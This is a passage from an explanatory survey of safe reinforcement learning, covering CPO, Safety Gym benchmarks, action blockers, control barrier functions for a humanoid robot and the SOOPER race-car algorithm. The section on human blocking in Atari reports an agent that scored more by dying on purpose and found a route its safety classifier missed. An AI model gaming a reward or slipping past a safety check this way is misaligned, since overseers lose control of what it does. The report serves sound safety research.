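Even the approximate problem is too hard to solve exactly for a large network. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives a simplified version, which treats reward and cost as linear functions of the change in the network's weights, and the distance between policies as a quadratic function of that change. CPO solves the simplified version and then shrinks the step until the estimates from its data satisfy the limits. It also calculates the penalty weight from scratch at each update, so the penalty weight cannot lag as it does in Lagrangian methods.

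CPO may still produce a policy that exceeds the limit. If no permitted step would bring the estimated cost back within the limit, CPO takes a step to reduce the cost, regardless of the effect on reward.

Achiam and colleagues also added a safety margin. A learned model predicts the chance that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps, and CPO adds this chance to the cost. Running towards the boundary therefore raises the ant's cost before it crosses.

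"Constrained Policy Optimization" tests its algorithm, CPO, on two tasks, running in a circle and collecting apples while avoiding bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in every test. A Lagrangian method with the same trust region usually met the limit by the end of training, but often over- or under-corrected before then. CPO nearly met the limit even without the added margin.

### Safety Gym

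Researchers had no common set of tasks for checking such results until OpenAI released *Safety Gym* in November 2019. OpenAI illustrated the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and drives, a small car, and a four-legged robot called Doggo. Each can learn to reach a series of goals, press the right buttons or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, the robot must avoid danger zones, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes in every episode, so the robot cannot memorise a safe route. Combining robot, task and difficulty gives 18 environments with safety constraints.

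Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and Ray and colleagues set the average cost limit at 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. Besides the final policy's reward and cost, they measured the cost rate, which is the total cost of training divided by the number of steps. A rate of 0.025 means that the robot kept to the limit on average during training. This rate still allows 250,000 unsafe steps in the 10 million that the two simpler robots trained for, and 2.5 million in the 100 million that Doggo trained for.

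They compared CPO with two standard algorithms that ignore costs, PPO and TRPO, and with Lagrangian versions of both. The table gives averages over all 18 combinations, relative to ordinary PPO:

| Algorithm | Final reward | Final cost above the limit | Cost rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
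| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian methods roughly met the limit, while CPO exceeded it on almost every task. This contradicted the 2017 result, although Achiam worked on both papers. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors in CPO and infer that the new tasks are harder than the old ones. They also left out the model that had given CPO its safety margin, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since CPO had nearly met the limit without it in 2017. The comparison used only three random seeds (runs with different random numbers) and hand-tuned settings.

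The Lagrangian methods made the robots safer but greatly reduced their reward. Doggo earned no reward with PPO-Lagrangian, and with TRPO-Lagrangian it earned about 5% of what it earned with ordinary PPO. Doggo could learn to walk, and simpler robots could learn to avoid hazards, but Doggo did not learn to do both with any of the methods.

### Violations that the final policy conceals

Newer benchmarks have kept much of this design. Safety-Gymnasium (2023) has similar navigation tasks and adds running robots with a speed limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) lists the benchmark's violations as touching or displacing hazards, leaving a safe region, or going too fast.

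According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many comparisons look only at the reward and cost of the final policy. Spoor and colleagues found that even this cost often exceeds the limit. They trained robots on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with ten seeds each, and averaged the results over the last 5% of training. In a navigation task with a cost limit of 10, the standard Lagrangian update finished with a reward of 6.6 and a cost of 9.1, while the PID version finished with a reward of 22.3 and a cost of 27.5. In a circle task with a limit of 25, the PID version stayed within the limit and earned a higher reward than the standard one. Neither update was consistently better. However, their PID version omitted the term that responds to rising costs, so they tested only part of Stooke and colleagues' idea.

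CPO has not done well in recent tests either. *SteinGate* (2026) compares it with a new method on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks. CPO's cost stayed close to or above the limit, with frequent violations during training.

Tomilin and colleagues measured what happens on the way to the final policy. Their CRAX benchmark has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, and again a limit of 25 per episode. They gave each method 500 million steps per run and ten seeds. Four of the methods were PPO-Lagrangian, its PID version, P3O, which keeps raising a penalty while the robot violates the limit, and FOCOPS, which uses a trust region as CPO does. Their final policies compare as follows:

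| Method | Met the limit (of 24) | Met it with the highest reward (of 24) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23 | 2 |
| PPO with PID | 19 | 1 |
| P3O | 17 | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 20 | 6 |

Some of the failures were narrow. PPO-Lagrangian failed only once, with a cost of 25.3. It also adapted reliably when Tomilin and colleagues changed the limit to 15 or 35. This is a strong result for someone who needs only a safe final policy and can train in a simulator.

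For training, they calculated the average overshoot, which is the average amount by which cost exceeded the limit, divided by the limit. Cautious episodes can't offset harmful ones in this measure, as they can in the cost rate. With a limit of 25, a robot whose cost alternates between 0 and 50 has the same cost rate as one with a steady cost of 25, but its average overshoot is 0.5 instead of zero.

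The difference was clearest on the easiest version of a task in which a humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit. All four final policies met the cost limit, so a table of final results would not show that only FOCOPS had stayed within it throughout training. But FOCOPS hardly learned to run, earning less than a tenth of PPO-Lagrangian's reward. P3O's average overshoot was more than 1. Since an episode lasts at most 2,000 steps, that adds up to more than 6 million units of cost above the limit in a single run.

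P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of the eight tasks, but it also had the largest overshoot on all but one. The PID version overshot less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either overshot, as its designers intended. But Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, find that it oscillates and often violates the limit. They adjust the penalty with another technique from control engineering, which reduced the number of violations by up to 74%.

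Early violations also occur with another new method, presented in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026). The share of episodes that violate the limit falls quickly on two navigation tasks. On two others, with Doggo and a race car, the paper reports low rates only towards the end of training.

Better control of the penalty can shorten the harmful period but has not removed it. Every method that Tomilin and colleagues measured clearly exceeded the limit when the robot had to push a block past hazards or circle inside a boundary. Ray and colleagues had pointed to one reason in 2019, which was that an agent that has no model of its environment and discards its old data must keep having unsafe experiences to keep learning from them.

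They suggested giving agents a memory or a model. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) gives the agent a model. Like Wachi and Sui's rover, the agent first expands what it can certify as safe and then seeks reward, but it certifies whole policies instead of squares on a map. The idealised version is provably safe in every episode with high probability. A practical version with neural networks learned from camera images and had significantly fewer violations than other methods in Safety Gym. Unlike Lagrangian methods, ActSafe needs a safe starting policy.

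## Atari players and a humanoid robot whose dangerous actions are blocked

An agent that learns about harm only from penalties has to cause some harm first. A more direct approach is to check every action before it takes effect. The agent's policy proposes an action, and a blocker, which may be a person, a classifier or a formula, allows it if it is safe and otherwise replaces it with a safe one. Unlike a switch to a backup policy, a block changes a single action and then returns control to the agent.

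The policy that acts is therefore the agent's policy combined with the blocker, and it determines the state-visitation distribution. If the agent at S keeps proposing to move to E and the blocker always stops it, the agent does no harm but learns nothing about E. If someone removes the blocker, the agent's own policy is as dangerous as it was at the start.

### What an agent learns from a blocked action

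Suppose a robot near a wall proposes a speed of 3 metres per second, and the blocker reduces it to 1. A proposal of 1.5 would have led to the same movement and the same reward. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing. The agent can't tell the unsafe proposals apart, so its data gives it no reason to move towards the safe ones. In the paper's simulated quadrotor example, the policy still proposed an unsafe action after 50 updates.

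A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction. If the penalty is half the square of the difference between the proposed and corrected speeds, a proposal of 1.5 earns 1 − 0.125 = 0.875 and a proposal of 3 earns 1 − 2 = −1, while a proposal of 1 keeps the full reward. The agent therefore gets more reward the closer its proposals are to the safe range. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) found that a penalty for triggering the blocker improved training in tests on a pendulum and a quadrotor.

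The agent could record the executed speed of 1 instead of its proposal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends this for the network that estimates the value of actions, since the proposed action never took place. The record is then accurate but has no data on a speed of 3, so the network may wrongly estimate that 3 is better. Krasowski and colleagues add that this record suits algorithms that can learn from another policy's data. Algorithms that learn only from their current policy need the original proposal.

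### Four and a half hours of human blocking

A person can block dangerous actions without first defining danger in a formula. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari video games. They call an action catastrophic if the human overseer considers it unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Since nobody minds if an Atari character dies, they chose one outcome per game to count as a catastrophe:

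| Game | Catastrophe | Result with blocking |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | The player shoots its own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | The player loses a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 per frame |

Without blocking, the agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. In Road Runner, blocking reduced the agent's death rate by a factor of 50, from 5,000 per million frames to about 100.

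Saunders and Sastry oversaw the agent themselves for about four and a half hours, with the game slowed down. They watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. In Pong, for example, the safe action was always to move up. The agent received a penalty for each blocked action. They then trained a neural network to imitate their decisions, and set it to block actions even when its confidence that they were catastrophic was fairly low. This classifier took over for the remaining 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

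An overseer could prevent all three catastrophes at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would have been much harder to prevent, because the decisive mistake may come hundreds of frames before the point is lost.

### Dangerous proposals that never stop

The penalty reduced the number of catastrophic actions the agent proposed but did not eliminate them. After mastering Pong, the agent still tried a catastrophic action about once every hundred episodes. In a comparison run, Saunders and colleagues stopped blocking actions after the human phase and relied on large penalties alone. The agent kept causing catastrophes at a low rate in all three games.

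The experimenters attributed the Pong agent's continued attempts at catastrophic actions to forgetting. An agent that avoids an action stops receiving penalties for it, and further training can overwrite what it has learned. The probability that the trained network assigned to a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and three in ten. When the experimenters stopped the learning and had the agent always choose its most probable action, the attempts ceased. When the agent followed the same rule but kept learning, it made about eight attempts per hundred episodes. An agent that continues to learn may therefore need a blocker permanently.

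The classifier also has to work in situations missing from its training data. In Road Runner, an agent can score more by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the easy first level. An early version of the classifier prevented this for 16 million frames. Then the agent learned to move along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote, its pursuer, to kill it. The classifier did not identify these actions as dangerous, probably because the screen looked unlike its training examples. The death rate rose almost to what it was without blocking.

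Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, which reduced the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Fatal actions that the classifier misses are more likely to occur in reinforcement learning than in random testing, because the agent gets a higher score whenever it finds one.

### How much labour blocking requires

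The agent's policy also determines what the classifier can learn. In Space Invaders, the agent started on the left and received penalties for shooting the left-hand barrier. It then stayed to the left of that barrier, so for many episodes it never went under the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that collecting enough examples would have taken 70 hours. They solved the problem by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right, which is easy in a game but may be impossible in the real world.

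They estimate the overseer's time as

time per observation × observations per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

For Pong, the labelling time was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. After the agent learned to avoid the forbidden zone, only about one observation in 100,000 was an attempted catastrophe. If the agent had been that careful from the start, labelling would have taken 0.8 seconds × 100,000 × 120, or about 110 days without a break. A safer agent therefore needs less blocking, but training a reliable blocker for it takes much more labelling time.

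A person must oversee the agent for longer when some dangers appear late. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every ledge it could fall from, which Saunders and colleagues estimate would take a year or more of the overseer's time. They suggest agents that seek out catastrophes early, while a person is watching, and systems that call the person only when the agent approaches something unfamiliar.

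Later systems use human interventions more efficiently, but most still require someone to watch. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one that treats the start of an intervention as a negative reward and another that stores the person's corrections as training data. Its own system trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do instead, and a human steps in only as a last resort.

### Control barrier functions

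When designers can describe the danger mathematically, a formula can replace the overseer. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use a control barrier function, which assigns each state a number h that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For a robot near an obstacle, h can be the distance between them. An action passes if

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant that the designers choose. The robot may approach the obstacle, but its permitted speed falls in proportion to the remaining distance. At the boundary h is zero, so h may no longer fall. This is less strict than the Lyapunov condition for the pendulum, since the robot only has to stay in the safe region, not move closer to a target.

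Suppose a robot is at position x in a corridor with a wall at 2 metres, so h = 2 − x. At speed v towards the wall, h changes at a rate of −v, and the condition becomes v ≤ α(2 − x). If the proposed speed meets this limit, the filter leaves it alone. Otherwise the closest permitted speed is the limit itself, so

v_safe = min( v_proposed, α(2 − x) )

With α = 2 per second and the robot at 1.5 metres, the limit is 1 metre per second. The filter leaves a proposed speed of 0.8 unchanged and reduces a proposed speed of 1.5 to 1.

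Simulated robots move in time steps. If each step lasts 0.1 seconds, a robot 0.5 metres from the wall and moving at the limit of 1 metre per second covers 0.1 metres in the first step. That leaves 0.4 metres and lowers the limit to 0.8 metres per second. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining distance, so the robot never reaches the wall. But with steps of 0.6 seconds, it would cover 0.6 metres in the first step and crash. Curved obstacles introduce an additional error, which Yang and colleagues prove becomes negligible as the steps get shorter. Their humanoid simulation used steps of 0.005 seconds.

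On a plane, the same reasoning gives

v_safe = v_proposed + (b − a·v_proposed) a / |a|²

whenever a·v_proposed is less than b. Here a is the gradient of h, which points directly away from the nearest obstacle, and b is −αh. The filter removes only the excess speed towards the obstacle and leaves any sideways motion unchanged. Because this is a single formula, thousands of simulated robots can use it at every step without solving an optimisation problem.

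The filter needs no examples of collisions, but the designers must supply h and a model of how actions change it. The guarantee also assumes that the robot moves at exactly the speed the filter sets, which is only roughly true of a walking humanoid.

### Why the filter needs a reward term

A robot whose goal lies behind a round obstacle can propose heading straight for the goal. The filter removes the excess speed towards the obstacle, and the remaining sideways motion can carry the robot around it, so the robot can earn its reward without learning to steer.

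Yang and colleagues wanted a policy that would work without the filter, so they added a term to the reward:

min( a·v_proposed − b, 0 ) + exp( −|v_proposed − v_safe|² / σ² ) − 1

The first part measures how far the proposal breaks the barrier condition, and the rest penalises its distance from the safe action. Both are zero for a safe proposal. In the corridor example, with σ = 0.5, a proposal of 1.5 metres per second scores −0.5 − 0.63 = −1.13, and a proposal of 3 scores −2 − 1 = −3. The robot moves at 1 metre per second in both cases, but the faster proposal now gets a lower reward. The robot also gets a signal before any collision, which is useful because collisions can be rare.

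They tested the two parts on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among randomly placed obstacles. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded in 1,000 random test environments:

| Used in training | Success with filter on | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and reward term | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward term only | not tested | 91.9% |
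| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

When the filter was removed after training, a policy trained with only the filter did worse than a policy that had never had one. The reward term alone came within 0.8 percentage points of the full method, a difference that could easily be chance with 1,000 environments. The filter mainly prevented violations during training and sped up learning. It may also make the finished policy more robust. When Yang and colleagues added random disturbances to the robot's motion, the full method succeeded 91.7% of the time without a filter, compared with 87.6% for the reward term alone.

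Even so, the full method failed in about one in 14 environments after the filter was removed. The barrier condition does not guarantee safety for a policy that has only learned to imitate it.

### A humanoid without its filter

Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, using 4,096 simulated copies. For obstacle avoidance, h was the distance between the robot and the nearest obstacle, with both treated as cylinders. For stairs, h was the horizontal distance from the swinging foot to the next riser. These simple measures didn't specify how to move the 12 joints of the lower body, so the neural network had to learn that.

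The real robot ran without a filter. It located obstacles with a camera and avoided them even when operators told it to walk into them. It could not see the stairs, but it climbed several flights indoors and outdoors by sensing the position and movement of its joints. On steps 30 centimetres high, the robot caught its feet and stumbled when using a policy trained without the barrier method, but it went up and down with the CBF-RL policy.

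These tests are demonstrations without success rates. The stair training also used a modified reward for lifting the feet and penalized force on the swinging foot, so the barrier may not account for all of the improvement.

### States that the filter keeps out of the data

In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) tested CBF-RL with a different learning algorithm on simulated robots crossing a shared space. With one robot and no filter at run time, at most 4% of episodes had a collision. With three robots that could not change speed instantly, 23% to 67% did. With four obstacles as well, few robots reached their goals. Gadipudi and colleagues explain that the reward term penalises approaching any obstacle, and every route through a crowded space approaches one.

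They also point out that a filter that prevents collisions keeps the robot out of near-collisions too, so the training data has few examples of what to do in one. Once the filter is removed, small errors can lead the robot into those states.

The researchers invent near-collisions, calculate what the filter would do in each, and train the policy to copy it. This is possible because the filter is a formula, so it can be applied to situations that no robot has been in. The policy also learns from the executed actions instead of the proposed ones. With robots that sensed only their surroundings, this method had no collisions in 1,800 episodes without a filter. In the hardest setting, leaving out the invented near-collisions led to collisions in 8% of episodes. With 16 robots together and no retraining, that version had collisions in every episode, compared with 7% for the full method.

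*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) points out that dependence on a filter does no harm if the filter stays on after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during and after training so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. But keeping the filter is not always practical. Yang and colleagues cite noisy sensors and the limited computing power of humanoids. Gadipudi and colleagues' joint filter for 20 robots took 16.9 of the 50 milliseconds available per step and required every robot's position.

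### If the robot can fall in a simulator

Every fall during the G1's training took place in a simulator, so its filter did not protect anyone at that stage. Robotics offers good evidence for the objection that simulators make safe exploration unnecessary. Figure AI's *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a humanoid that learned to walk from years of simulated experience, generated in a few hours. The policy worked on the real robot without adjustment.

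Such training usually relies on domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and mass so that the policy works in many slightly different simulators. *AGILE* (2026), a training method for humanoids, used it to overcome failures caused by inaccurate models of motors and contact. The objection is therefore often right for walking.

A policy can transfer well enough to do its task and still break its safety limit. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) trained policies for a small race car and a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, under a cost limit. With ordinary domain randomisation, the policies met the limit in simulation but clearly exceeded it on the real machines. The Go1 still performed its task about as well as it did with the paper's safer method, so the violation could not be detected from task performance.

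They also prove a bound on the difference. The real cost is at most the simulated cost plus

γL / (1−γ) × average mismatch

where L is a Lipschitz constant for the future cost. The mismatch is the difference between the next states in the simulator and in reality, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in simulation. With γ = 0.99 and L = 10, an average mismatch of 0.01 allows an extra cost of up to 9.9. The policy therefore also determines how much the simulator's errors matter. A robot that moves slowly over flat ground may avoid them, while one that skids around corners may encounter them constantly.

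The SPiDR algorithm adds a penalty to the cost wherever differently randomised simulators predict different outcomes. Its policies met the limit across five trials with the car and ten with the Go1. But if every simulator leaves out the same effect, the penalty will not account for the resulting error.

Real data can correct a simulator, but someone has to collect it. In *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, Dao and Fern (2026) substantially reduced a robot's drift with less than five minutes of real data. They run the current policy on the real robot, adjust the simulator until its data matches the robot's, and train again. The corrected simulator is accurate mainly around the states and actions of that policy. An improved policy may go beyond them, and the first run on the real robot still carries a risk.

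People are even harder to simulate than motors. Saunders and colleagues point out that people may change their strategy in response to the agent, and that tasks involving people are the ones where safety matters most. Even for machines, SPiDR's guarantee assumes that some policy can meet the limit once the penalty for uncertainty is added. If none can, the only options, according to As and colleagues, are to improve the simulator or learn safely in the real world.

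## A race car that falls back on a cautious policy

A simulator may be accurate enough to train a cautious driver even if it is too inaccurate to train a good one. Wendl and colleagues start from a cautious policy and improve it during real use. They tested their algorithm, SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), in simulation and on a small remote-controlled race car that had to drive around tyres to reach a goal.

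### A safe policy that performs badly

The researchers call the starting policy the prior policy because it contains what the agent knows before it starts learning online. For the main simulated tests, they trained it with SPiDR's penalty for disagreement between simulators. A prior policy can also be learned from recorded data, if training penalises it for going where the data is sparse.

DOPE also relies on a safe baseline policy, but runs it for whole episodes. SOOPER can begin an episode with a new policy and switch to the prior policy partway through, using the prior policy as a backup. SOOPER also uses the prior policy as the starting point for the new one, which matters when the agent is unlikely to discover how to do the task by chance.

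Wendl and colleagues tested this second use on a Safety Gym task by halving the radius of the goal. SOOPER's prior policy came from the version with the larger goal. Agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes. Another agent started from the prior policy, but its only backup was a hand-written braking rule, which keeps a robot safe without moving it closer to the goal. This agent kept to the cost limit but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

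### Cost so far and cost to come

SOOPER limits the expected total cost of an episode to a budget C. Before each step t, the new policy proposes an action a_t in the current state s_t, and the agent takes it only if

cost so far + γ^t Q(s_t, a_t) < C

Q(s_t, a_t) is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking action a_t in state s_t and then following the prior policy. If the total reaches the budget, the prior policy takes over for the rest of the episode.

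Suppose the budget is 10, the car has incurred a cost of 4, and there is no discounting. If Q is 5, the total is 9 and the car takes the proposed action. If Q is 7, the total is 11 and the car falls back on the prior policy.

The car can still fall back and expect to stay within its cost limit, because the total of 11 includes the action it has just rejected. At the previous step, the cost so far might have been 3 and the estimate 6, made up of 1 for the action and 5 for following the prior policy afterwards. Taking that action brought the cost so far to 4, so switching to the prior policy now gives an expected total of 9. Every action that passes the check leaves the car able to fall back at the next step. SafeMPC keeps the rest of its old plan for the same reason.

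The estimate of 5 is an average over the random events of the next step. A skid might put the car where the prior policy will incur a cost of 8, for a total of 12, an outcome that a budget on expected cost allows.

The car may enter places that the prior policy would never go near, as long as the prior policy could take over there without exceeding the remaining budget. The car can therefore explore more in an episode that has gone well so far than in one where it has already hit a tyre.

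### How uncertainty enters the estimate

The agent learns a model of how the car responds to steering and throttle. For each state and action, the model gives a predicted next state and an epistemic uncertainty σ. SOOPER computes Q, its estimate of the prior policy's cost, by using the predicted dynamics and adding a penalty of λσ to the cost of every step. Ideally, Q would be the cost under the worst model consistent with the data, but finding that model is intractable.

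In the example, suppose the model predicts a total cost of 3 over ten steps, and λ is 10. If σ is 0.04 at each step, the penalties add up to 4 and Q is 7, so the car falls back. Once more data has reduced σ to 0.02, the penalties add up to 2 and Q is 5. The car may now take an action that it previously had to reject, even though the action's predicted cost is still 3.

The safety proof requires a much larger λ:

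λ = M · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √n) β / w

M is an upper bound on the cost of a step, n is the number of values that describe the state, β is the width of the model's margins in standard deviations, and w is the standard deviation of the noise. With M = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 4, β = 2 and w = 0.1, λ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.02 at each of ten steps would then add more than 1,100 to the estimate, even though the discounted cost of an episode can't exceed 100. An agent with this penalty could explore only where its model was extremely accurate.

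Wendl and colleagues also varied λ directly, on a task in which a cart swings up a pole. Raising λ made the agent keep to its budget more reliably but reduced its reward.

### Practice in a learned model

After every episode, SOOPER adds the new data to its model and trains the next policy on episodes simulated with that model, where crashes do no harm. A simulated episode ends as soon as the check would have triggered the prior policy. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from there.

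For example, suppose a short route between the tyres earns 3 before the check triggers the prior policy, which is then sure to earn at least 4, so the route is worth 7 in the simulated episode. The agent learns to take a slightly wider route if it earns 9 without triggering the check, but keeps the short route if the only routes that avoid the fallback earn 5.

Without the early ending, the short route might appear to be worth 12, because the simulated episode would not show the prior policy taking over. The agent would keep choosing this route and earn about 7 each time. Wendl and colleagues tested a version without the early ending on the pole task and the simulated race car. Its costs stayed high, while SOOPER's costs fell and SOOPER used the prior policy less and less often. The early ending therefore addresses the weakness of action filters that silently correct an agent's proposed actions.

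SAILR, the algorithm in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), also trains its agent on a modified problem that ends when the backup policy intervenes. This happens when the agent's proposed action is riskier than the backup policy's action by more than a threshold. The reward for ending this way is a design choice, set low so that the agent learns to avoid interventions and can eventually do without them.

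The size of that reward can change what the agent learns. In the example, a final reward of −10 would make the short route worth −7, so the agent would prefer a route worth 5, even though the short route really earns 7. SOOPER's final reward is pessimistic, so it can be too low, but it approaches the true value as the model improves.

### One objective or two phases

Like DOPE, SOOPER offsets its pessimism about cost with a bonus for uncertainty. It trains each new policy to maximise

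Σ γ^t ( reward + κσ )

where κ is the weight of the bonus. If one route earns 9 with a total uncertainty of 0.5 and another earns 8 with a total uncertainty of 2, then with κ = 1 they score 9.5 and 10. The agent tries the second route. If the measurements reduce its uncertainty to 0.5 without revealing any extra reward, its score drops to 8.5 and the agent returns to the first.

The safety check applies to every action on the real car, so the bonus does not weaken it. But a badly chosen κ reduces reward. On the pole task, the agent failed to enlarge its safe set when κ was too small and spent too long exploring when κ was too large.

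ActSafe, by As and colleagues, instead enlarges its safe set before pursuing reward. In this first phase, which lasts a fixed number of episodes, it runs the certified policy expected to encounter the most uncertainty.

The idealised version of ActSafe certifies new policies by their similarity to ones it has already certified. Suppose the budget is 10 and a certified policy has a cost of at most 8. ActSafe can then certify every policy within a distance of 2, where distance is a bound on how much the cost could differ between the two policies. If new data shows that the first policy has a cost of at most 6, the permitted distance grows to 4.

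As and colleagues prove that ActSafe is safe and that, with probability at least 1−δ, its final policy is close to the best one it could reach by a given number of such expansions. The required number of episodes grows at least with the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies the number of episodes by 64 or more. The theorem also doesn't limit how badly the agent can perform during the first phase, which would be acceptable for a robot in a test hall but not for one that has to do its job while it learns.

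A separate phase can still be the better choice when rewards are rare. On a version of the pole task with sparse rewards, As and colleagues compared ActSafe with an agent that received uncertainty bonuses, one that pursued only reward, and one that explored with random actions. Only ActSafe and the agent with bonuses found useful policies, and ActSafe did better. The comparison did not include SOOPER, which came later.

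ActSafe's tests with camera images also began with a warm-up of 200,000 steps during which the agent did not have to be safe. ActSafe explains that a neural network with random weights cannot assess danger, and compares the warm-up to collecting data under supervision. The warm-up made up less than 5% of the data, but the results leave out any violations that occurred during it.

*Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Cost-Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li et al., 2026) likewise uses uncertainty to guide exploration while limiting the safety cost incurred during data collection. Li et al. report that their method, COX-Q, kept this cost under control in tests on speed limits, navigation and driving.

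### What the proofs assume

SOOPER's first theorem establishes that, with probability at least 1−δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. The second establishes that, with the same probability, the regret over N episodes is at most about

Γ^3.5 √N

Γ is the most information the measurements could give about the dynamics. If the dynamics are smooth, Γ grows very slowly and the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. If Γ grew as fast as the seventh root of N, the regret bound would grow in proportion to N and would no longer show that the agent improves.

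SOOPER's regret theorem covers all of learning, whereas ActSafe's covers only the final policy. The broader guarantee is possible because SOOPER optimizes for reward from the first episode.

Both theorems need a calibrated model, meaning one whose margins all hold at once with high probability. They also assume normally distributed noise, known Lipschitz constants, and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are relative to the kernel.

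The most demanding assumption is about the prior policy, which must stay within the budget under every model the agent considers possible at the start. In the real world, its cost from every state must also be no higher than that of the best safe policy, even from states the prior policy would never enter.

If the prior policy fails only the second of these conditions, SOOPER can still be safe, but it may never find the best policy. Suppose the best policy takes a bend at high speed and has a total cost of 5, with 3 incurred before the bend and 2 after it. The prior policy has learned to drive only slowly, and would incur 8 if it took over in the bend. The total would then be 3 + 8 = 11, so with a budget of 10, the check stops the car from entering the bend at that speed. A perfect model of the car would not change this. Wendl and colleagues note that SOOPER then converges to the best policy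 among those that always let the car hand over safely to the prior policy.

The guarantee fails altogether if the prior policy is unsafe. *SafeExplorer* (2026) studies robots whose recovery policy often fails. It compares methods that use the same recovery policy in the same situations and differ only in how they learn from the steps that policy controls.

### Five tasks with the wrong physics

Wendl and colleagues first tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid, the cart and pole, and a race car. They trained each prior policy with one set of physical properties and continued learning with another. For the race car, they trained the prior policy in a model that ignored the interaction between the tyres and the ground.

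They compared SOOPER with three other methods, all starting from the same prior policies:

- SAILR switches to the prior policy when an action is too risky.
- CRPO raises the reward while the cost is within the limit and otherwise reduces the cost.
- Primal-Dual is a Lagrangian method like those tested in Safety Gym.

CRPO and Primal-Dual do not guarantee safety during learning, but they are the methods an engineer would normally use to improve a policy from a simulator. The test measured safety by the highest cost at any point in training, which is stricter than using the cost of the final policy. However, each measurement was an average over 128 episodes, so it would not reveal an occasional episode with a very high cost.

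SOOPER stayed within budget on all five tasks. On each task, it matched or outperformed every other method that stayed within budget on that task. Each experiment used five random seeds.

When Wendl and colleagues combined SOOPER's safety check with CRPO, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly and earned less reward than with the full method. The check therefore keeps the agent safe, and training with early endings accounts for much of the performance. SOOPER reached similar final results from three prior policies of different quality. It also stayed within its budget when random disturbances changed every action by up to an eighth of its full range, although its proofs do not cover such noise.

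In another test, the agent had to swing the pole upright without letting the cart leave a marked zone. It saw the cart and pole only through three successive greyscale images of 64 by 64 pixels. The prior policy had already learned to condense such images into a short list of numbers, and SOOPER learned its model of the dynamics from those numbers. SOOPER came close to the best possible performance and, Wendl and colleagues report, was the only method tested that kept to the constraint throughout.

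### Twice the reward on a real car

The real car made 60 decisions per second, and both its controls and the cameras that tracked it introduced delays. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of touching a tyre equalled the car's kinetic energy at that moment, so a collision at twice the speed had four times the cost. Leaving the arena also had a cost.

The prior policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as the prior policy, and the cost stayed within the budget throughout. Wendl and colleagues ran the experiment with five random seeds, then repeated it with a prior policy trained on 25,000 recorded steps from the real car (less than ten minutes of driving). SOOPER again improved the policy within the budget.

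This is stronger evidence than a simulation would give, because the agent learned under the real delays and tyre behaviour that simulators get wrong. But it covers only one car on one task. Even if all five runs in the first experiment were free of violations, that would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 45% per run.

The proofs don't cover these experiments either. The proofs use a Gaussian process or another model with calibrated margins, while the practical version trains several neural networks and treats the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. If the networks predict that the car will stop after 1.00, 1.02 and 1.04 metres, the spread is small, but the car may need 1.5 metres on a surface missing from the training data. The check would then approve actions that it should reject. Wendl and colleagues found the spread reliable in practice, and their results support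 this for the conditions they tested.

SOOPER also learns in episodes, so the car must be reset to a starting position after each one. SageDynX does not require resets. Wendl and colleagues name learning without resets as an open problem, along with limits on the probability of entering particular states.

### Checking a policy against many possible cars

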